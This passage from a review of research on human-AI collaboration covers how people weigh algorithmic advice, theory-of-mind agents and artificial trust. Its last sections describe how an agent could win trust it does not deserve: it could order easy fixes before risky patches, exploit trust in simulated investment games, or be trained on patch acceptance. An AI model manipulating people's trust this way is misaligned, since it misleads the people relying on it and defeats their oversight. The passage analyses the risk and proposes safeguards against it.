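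Some evidence suggests that doctors make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Better knowledge of the AI's accuracy might correct the first mistake but would not correct the second.

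In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information and to a lesser extent because they underrated the AI. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

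### How people weigh an algorithm's advice

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people adjust how much weight they give an algorithm based on what they privately know. They expected people to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights every time. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

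Suppose a shopkeeper forecasts sales of two products, always taking the midpoint between her own forecast and an algorithm's. For one product, she knows about a local festival that the algorithm has no data on. For the other, she has no information that the algorithm lacks.

| Product | Algorithm's forecast | Her own forecast | Midpoint | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the festival | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
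| Not affected | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

She follows the algorithm too closely for the first product and not closely enough for the second. The midpoint of the two forecasts is off by 15 on average, compared with 20 for the algorithm and 10 for her own forecasts, so she would have done better to ignore the algorithm. No other fixed weighting of the two would beat her own forecasts here. But if she started from the algorithm's forecast and changed it only for facts that it lacked, she could get both products right.

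In the first experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's using fixed weights, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, which reduced the error by 25% even when the algorithm's workings remained hidden. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's predictions only because of their private information. This reduced the error by 34%.

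Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a general result about such weights. They assume that on each kind of case, the team's error is a weighted average of the two partners' errors. If the algorithm is at least as accurate as the human on average, the team beats both only when

(H − A) · average(w) < covariance(w, a − h).

Here w is the weight on the human for each kind of case, h and a are the human's and the algorithm's errors on it, and H and A are their average errors. The covariance is positive if the human gets more weight where the human does better. With a fixed weight, the covariance is zero, so the team cannot beat the algorithm. The assumption does not always hold for numerical forecasts, because if one partner guesses too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel, and even a fixed weight can help.

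### Telling people what the AI cannot see

People also struggle with private information when they work together. According to *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has. Effective teams develop a shared understanding of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory.

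Users of AI systems often don't know which facts the system has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes workers on a child-abuse hotline who had both an AI system's risk prediction and the caller's account. The workers were unsure which information the system had and wanted more help understanding this.

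Holstein and colleagues tested whether telling people what a model cannot observe would help. Their 664 participants predicted the prices of 24 houses from a list of features and a model's prediction. The model lacked some of these features, which differed in how much they revealed about the price. Participants learned the actual price after each prediction for only the first 12 houses. The researchers compared three versions of the task that drew different amounts of attention to the missing features. Some participants got reminders throughout the task of exactly which features the model lacked.

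The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but did not make their predictions more accurate. Among people with less experience browsing houses for sale, pointing out missing features only during the training phase reduced accuracy. Reminding them of the specific features during the later predictions countered this effect.

In all three versions of the house-price task, people with the model did better than the model alone, so they may already have been using some of the missing information. That would have left less room for improvement, and could explain why the task didn't show the benefit that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found from telling people which features an algorithm used.

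Someone who knows that the model lacks a fact also needs to know how much to adjust the prediction for it. The doctor in the first example knew that her test result multiplied the odds by 4, while the participants had to work out how much each feature was worth. A missing feature may also be related to one that the model has. Suppose a model's inputs include a house's age but not the quality of its finish, and new houses tend to have better finishes. Its prediction for a new house then already includes part of the value of a good finish, and a buyer who adds the full value counts that part twice.

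### When a team can beat its better member

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition for complementarity that makes no assumptions about how either partner reaches an answer. They consider yes-or-no questions that a human and an AI each answer before the human makes a final decision. Their main theorem also assumes that when the two agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The team then beats both partners if, and only if, two things are true:

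- When the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time.
- When it follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

The team's decisions differ from the AI's only where the human overrules it, so the team can beat the AI only if more of those decisions are right than wrong. Likewise, the team can beat the human working alone only if the AI is right more often than wrong in the cases where the human gives way to it.

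The researchers examined data from seven clinical studies, and human-AI teams did better than either partner alone in three of them. In one of the other four, radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 77%. At least one of the two was right in 95% of cases, so the team could have done much better. But when they disagreed, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 cases and were right in only 46% of those. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right 69% of the time.

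The counts reported by Campagner and colleagues are stronger evidence that doctors stick with their own wrong answers than that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it, as they suggest. In all four unsuccessful studies, doctors kept their own answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements with the AI and were wrong in most of those cases. In all three successful studies, doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, which fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations do best when the human outperforms the AI.

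Guo, Wu and Yiu claim that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a certain threshold. Partners who make the same mistakes plausibly cannot correct each other, but the exact threshold is doubtful because the simplified formula conflicts with the explanation given for it. The threshold rises with the partners' accuracy in the formula, but Guo, Wu and Yiu write that highly accurate partners need almost uncorrelated errors, which implies a low threshold.

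These results matter for a person who knows only the AI's average accuracy and her own, so she has no reason to treat one disagreement differently from another. On a yes-or-no question, she can always follow the AI, always follow her own judgment, or choose between them at random. Always following the AI makes the team exactly as accurate as the AI, and none of these strategies will on average beat the more accurate of the two. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showing that combining answers based on overall accuracy alone generally cannot achieve complementarity.

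A calibrated estimate for each case helps, but may not be enough. Suppose half of all patients like the one in the first example have the disease. The doctor's test result alone then gives a probability of 0.8, and the AI estimates 0.7. Both estimates can be perfectly calibrated, yet the correct combined estimate is 0.90 if the AI didn't have the test result and 0.7 if it had already used it. No rule that uses only these two numbers can be right in both cases. The doctor has to find out what information the AI's estimate already includes, or learn from past cases how often patients with the same pair of estimates had the disease.

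## AI systems that model their human partner

The doctor in the previous section had to find out which facts the AI's estimate already included. An AI system could take over some of this work if it modeled what its user knows. For example, if a coding agent predicts that the programmer has missed an unchanged timeout setting, it can mention the setting in its note.

### Two levels of modelling

A person and an AI system have a mutual theory of mind when each has a theory of the other's mind and revises it in response to the other's feedback. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) credits this idea to Wang and colleagues (2021). The AI's theory has two levels, which match the first-order and second-order models described earlier. With a first-order model, a coding agent might predict that the programmer wants the double charges fixed tonight. With a second-order model, it might predict that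 she assumes the agent never touches the database. She won't look for changes there, so the agent should warn her when its patch makes one.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second level with an example in which a person and an AI agent must put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, and each can fetch one. They cannot talk but can see each other move. If the agent expects the person to take the nearest tool, the hydrant, regardless of what the agent does, it makes the longer trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch and adapt, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is more efficient.

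### An agent trained on people's beliefs about its goal

Yu and colleagues tested this idea with a game on an 8-by-8 grid. The person and the AI each had their own pair of goals, such as a star and a triangle. They scored if both reached the same shape, but not if they chose different shapes or collided. They could not send messages, so each had to infer the other's goal from its moves.

The researchers first recorded 190 people playing towards goals they had been assigned, and trained a program to predict each move. It predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not seen before, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone takes the shortest path. They then modelled what a person believes about the AI's goal. The model assumes that the person expects the AI to move as people do, and updates by Bayes' rule:

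P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) · Π P(move | position, goal).

Suppose the person thinks the star and the triangle are equally likely. The AI takes a step that a player heading for the star would take 60% of the time and a player heading for the triangle would take 40% of the time. The person now thinks the star is 60% likely. A step with chances of 90% and 10% would have raised that to 90%, so it can be worth taking even if it makes the route slightly longer.

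The researchers trained a belief-aware agent by having it play with a simulated partner that inferred the agent's goal in this way and responded. They trained a second agent with a partner that moved like a person but ignored what the AI did. In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The belief-aware agent performed best, and did significantly better than the agent trained on behaviour alone (p < 0.0001).

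In simulations, this advantage depended on the partner. With a simulated partner that inferred the AI's goal, the belief-aware agent scored 0.77 and the behaviour-only agent 0.66. With a partner that ignored the AI's moves, the belief-aware agent did worse, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.63. An agent can do worse by assuming that people infer its intentions when they don't. The result with real players suggests that enough of them inferred the AI's intentions in this game for the belief-aware agent to have an advantage.

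In another experiment, people watched an agent move and tried to guess its goal. When the agent took the shortest path or moved like a person, they were right only about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did much better when the researchers had trained the agent to make its goal easy to infer. The belief-aware agent may therefore have done well partly because its moves were clearer, but the published comparison does not separate this effect from better prediction of its partner.

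### A robot that reports what the user has missed

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that models what a person believes about the world, whereas the AI in the grid game modelled beliefs about itself. The online experiment adapts the false-belief task from psychology. Each of the 110 participants saw a virtual room with a teddy bear and a ball before fog covered it. They then told a robot which toy to tidy away first, without knowing that the toys had swapped places.

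The robot came in four versions, and each participant met one of them:

- The first took account of both beliefs and wishes. It said that somebody had moved the toys and asked whether to pick up this one or go to the other.
- The second took account of beliefs only. It said that the toys had changed places and picked up the one it had reached.
- The third took account of wishes only. It went where the participant had sent it and picked up the toy there without mentioning the swap.
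- The fourth took account of neither, and went to the place the participant had not chosen.

Participants rated the first two robots higher for helping them understand what had changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a robot that considers desires and beliefs reduces misunderstandings. However, they did not ask participants where they thought the toys were, so the study measured how helpful the robot seemed, not whether participants still held a false belief. The first two robots also told people about the swap, so a robot that announced every change without modeling anyone's beliefs might have done as well in a room with two toys. In a busier setting, the robot would have to choose what to announce, and a model of what the user has already seen would be more useful.

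Modelling more of the user's mind did not reliably produce more trust in this study. The researchers had expected people to trust the most transparent robot most. The robot that considered both the user's beliefs and wishes scored highest on transparency, but people trusted the one that considered only beliefs most. It was also the only one they trusted significantly more than the robot that considered neither (p = 0.014 for trust in its performance and 0.006 for moral trust). After a correction for comparing six pairs of robots, only the difference in moral trust would remain significant.

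### Team scores and the feeling of being understood

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured both a team's results and how the person felt about the AI. In the game, a person and an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini cooked burgers to order in a shared kitchen with narrow aisles. Every 75 time steps, the agent's theory-of-mind module summarized the person's habits, such as whether they started with the most urgent orders, and suggested how the agent should adapt. The 68 participants each played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which agent had it. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table gives the average of the players' best scores.

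| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score in any group, but it did make people feel that the agent understood them slightly better (d = 0.336). Participants mostly judged the agent's understanding by whether its actions complemented theirs, for example whether it avoided repeating a job they had already started. The teams that could not send messages scored highest, and most people who could send them averaged fewer than one per game. They reported that even clicking a button to send a ready-made message added to their workload and hurt their play.

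Zhang and colleagues had first tested the module with a scripted partner. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it, which they describe as a significant improvement. But each average comes from only ten games, and the scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12). In *DPMT* (2025), an agent with a more elaborate theory of mind scored highest with human partners on all three maps of a real-time game. However, those partners were told to follow a fixed strategy, which makes a person easier to model.

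Another possible reason for the null result is that the module had little to infer in the kitchen, where both players could see the orders, the ingredients and each other. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) argues that people use advanced theory of mind in only some of their interactions. For example, someone whose colleague asks them to open a window in a hot office just does it, and starts to think about the colleague's reasons only if they notice that the colleague is sitting closer to the window. The paper also cites work on cooperative counting tasks, in which partners needed to think about each other to find a strategy, but could then follow it without further thought as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same.

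*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that good collaboration requires mutual adaptation, not an AI with a theory of mind. The belief-aware agent is evidence against the strong version of this view because it outperformed agents trained to work with many kinds of partner, although it did so in a game where the whole task was to coordinate on an unstated goal. A coding agent that always runs the tests and lists the files it changed may serve the programmer well most of the time without modelling her.

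### Better test scores and better help

Developers can also try to make a language model a better assistant by improving its general theory of mind. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this. One prompt told the model to foresee what might happen next and reflect on it, and another told it to take the user's perspective. The other two methods trained the model further, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers applied all four methods to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The methods raised the models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about the characters.

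In simulated conversations with users about mathematics, physics and moral questions, none of the methods reliably helped. GPT-4o alone reached 83.2% accuracy, and its modified versions reached between 82.6% and 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%. Results for coding and document editing were also mixed, with no statistically significant improvement.

The methods did better in emotional support. On one set of counselling conversations, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58, with clear gains in listening and empathy. When a user said only that they had taken photos at an art gallery, the original model offered to answer questions, while the modified ones suggested what the user might want to talk about. But extra training with reinforcement learning lowered the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B's score for ethical conduct from 5.92 to 5.52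 on a second set of conversations.

Gong and colleagues then had 100 people talk to the models about problems such as academic pressure and rank the replies without knowing which model had written them. They slightly preferred the models with the two prompts, but the preference was not significant for either GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama-3.1-8B (p = 0.94). The measured gains in empathy were apparently too small for users to notice.

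One explanation is that answering questions about characters in a story is a different skill from anticipating what the current user needs. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant directly on the second skill. The assistant drafts a response, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft up to three times if the predicted reply is dissatisfied, before showing the user the result. During training, the researchers compared each prediction with a simulated user's actual reply, including replies to drafts the assistant had discarded.

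| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Drafting and revising, no training in prediction | Drafting and revising, with training in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 74.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Coding tests passed | 48.9% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Word overlap with the intended document | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

The last column has the best score in every row, but about two-thirds of the gain in mathematics came from drafting and revising, without any training in prediction. The coding scores have standard errors of about 3 points, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Training in prediction also reduced the number of user replies needed by 8% for coding and 17% for writing.

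Predicting the user's reply cannot supply facts that only the user knows. Zeng and colleagues note that an assistant missing such facts should ask for them, because revising on a guess would make it overconfident. Yet its scores fell when they trained it in a way that kept it asking more questions, so an assistant also has to choose questions that are worth the user's time.

No people took part in this study. The user was simulated by a larger model from the same family as the assistant, which may have been easier for the assistant to predict than a person. The researchers call a study with human users the most important next step. For now, the grid game provides the clearest evidence that modelling the user's mind improves results with real people.

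### Artificial trust

An AI system that works with people also has to decide when to rely on them. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) uses the term "artificial trust" for an artificial agent's reasoning about how trustworthy a person is. The agent can use this reasoning to decide whether to hand over a task, keep it or offer help.

Centeio Jorge argues that what makes someone trustworthy depends on the task. If success only requires being somewhere on time, punctuality may be all that matters. For most tasks, the person must be able to do the work and choose to do it. She found that weighing a task's benefits, such as a reward, against the time and effort it takes could often explain people's choices. She calls the result of this weighing their willingness.

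Suppose a coding agent has to divide two jobs between itself and a programmer. It estimates her chance of completing each job well by multiplying her competence by her willingness.

| Job | Her competence | Her willingness | Product | Agent's own chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 40 routine tests | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Decide which customers get refunds | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

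If the agent considers only competence, it gives her both jobs. If it also considers willingness, it writes the tests itself and leaves the refunds to her. This raises the expected number of jobs done well from 1.43 to 1.66.

Willingness is hard to infer from behaviour, so Centeio Jorge suggests that machines ask people about it. In one of her studies, people wanted artificial teammates to take their preferences into account except in urgent or high-stakes work, when they cared most about efficiency.

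Artificial trust could also affect how an agent treats a person's approval. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than at the start. An agent that estimated how carefully its user was checking commands could stop relying on late approvals as a safeguard and ask for a second reviewer.

But a wrong estimate can harm the person. If an agent underestimates a programmer and never gives her difficult jobs, it gets no evidence that could correct the estimate, and she may lose the chance to practise. Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to trust or distrust people could undermine people's autonomy, and lists social exclusion and mutual distrust among the risks. She also holds that an agent's trust in a person affects that person's trust in the agent, so a misjudgment by one can cause a misjudgment by the other.

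### Raising trust without deserving it

An agent that can predict how its behaviour affects a person's trust can also choose its behaviour for that effect. This is called trust-aware planning, and it can be useful. A coding agent might start with faults whose fixes are easy to undo, so that the programmer can learn how good it is at little risk. But the same ability allows an agent to gain trust that it does not deserve:

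1. A second-order model tells the agent which actions will raise the person's trust.
2. Some of these actions are easier than doing better work.
3. If the agent's reward depends on how much the person relies on it, training will favour the easier actions.

There is evidence for the second premise. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations alone raised people's confidence in a model's answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruocco and colleagues in which people watched a robot take a false-belief test and then played an investment game with it. On average, they invested more in a robot that showed a higher level of theory of mind, although understanding false beliefs does not show that a robot will return the money. Seeming to understand people can itself raise trust. Players in the burger game likewise felt better understood by an agent even though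 it did not improve their score.

The third premise depends on what the developer rewards. In the grid game, the person and the AI earned the same points, so the agent had nothing to gain by misleading its partner. But in the simulated trust games, a trustee who modelled the investor's beliefs could earn more by winning the investor's trust and then exploiting it. A developer that trains a coding agent on how often users accept its patches rewards the agent for getting users to rely on it, whether or not the patches are good.

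An agent can do this without saying anything false, just by choosing the order of its jobs. Suppose it fixes ten one-line faults correctly and then offers to work on the old billing service, where only 60% of its patches are good. If the programmer just counts successes, with the rule used earlier, she puts its chance of success at 11/12, or 0.92. This is above her threshold of 0.7, so she merges its patches, for an average value of −10 each, compared with −5 for declining them.

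The usual safeguard is to aim for calibrated trust instead of high trust. Centeio Jorge makes a related point when she writes that high mutual trust helps a team only if it is appropriate. A simple way to build this into training would be to reward

task result − λ · (person's estimate − true chance)²,

where λ sets how much calibration counts. In the example, the gap of 0.32 between 0.92 and 0.60 would lower the agent's reward, and it could avoid this by warning the programmer that the old service has few tests.

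This safeguard has weaknesses. It requires someone to know the true chance, and if an overconfident agent uses its own estimate instead, it will raise the programmer's trust too high. The agent also has to infer her estimate from her actions, and she may merge a patch she doubts because customers are waiting. If λ is too large, an agent she underestimates could reduce the gap by doing worse work. The penalty also has to apply to each kind of job separately, since trust that is right on average can still be too high for billing and too low for web pages.

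The programmer can partly protect herself by choosing the trial jobs. If she picks five past faults from the old service and the agent fixes three, the same counting rule gives 4/7, or 0.57, so she declines its patches for that service.
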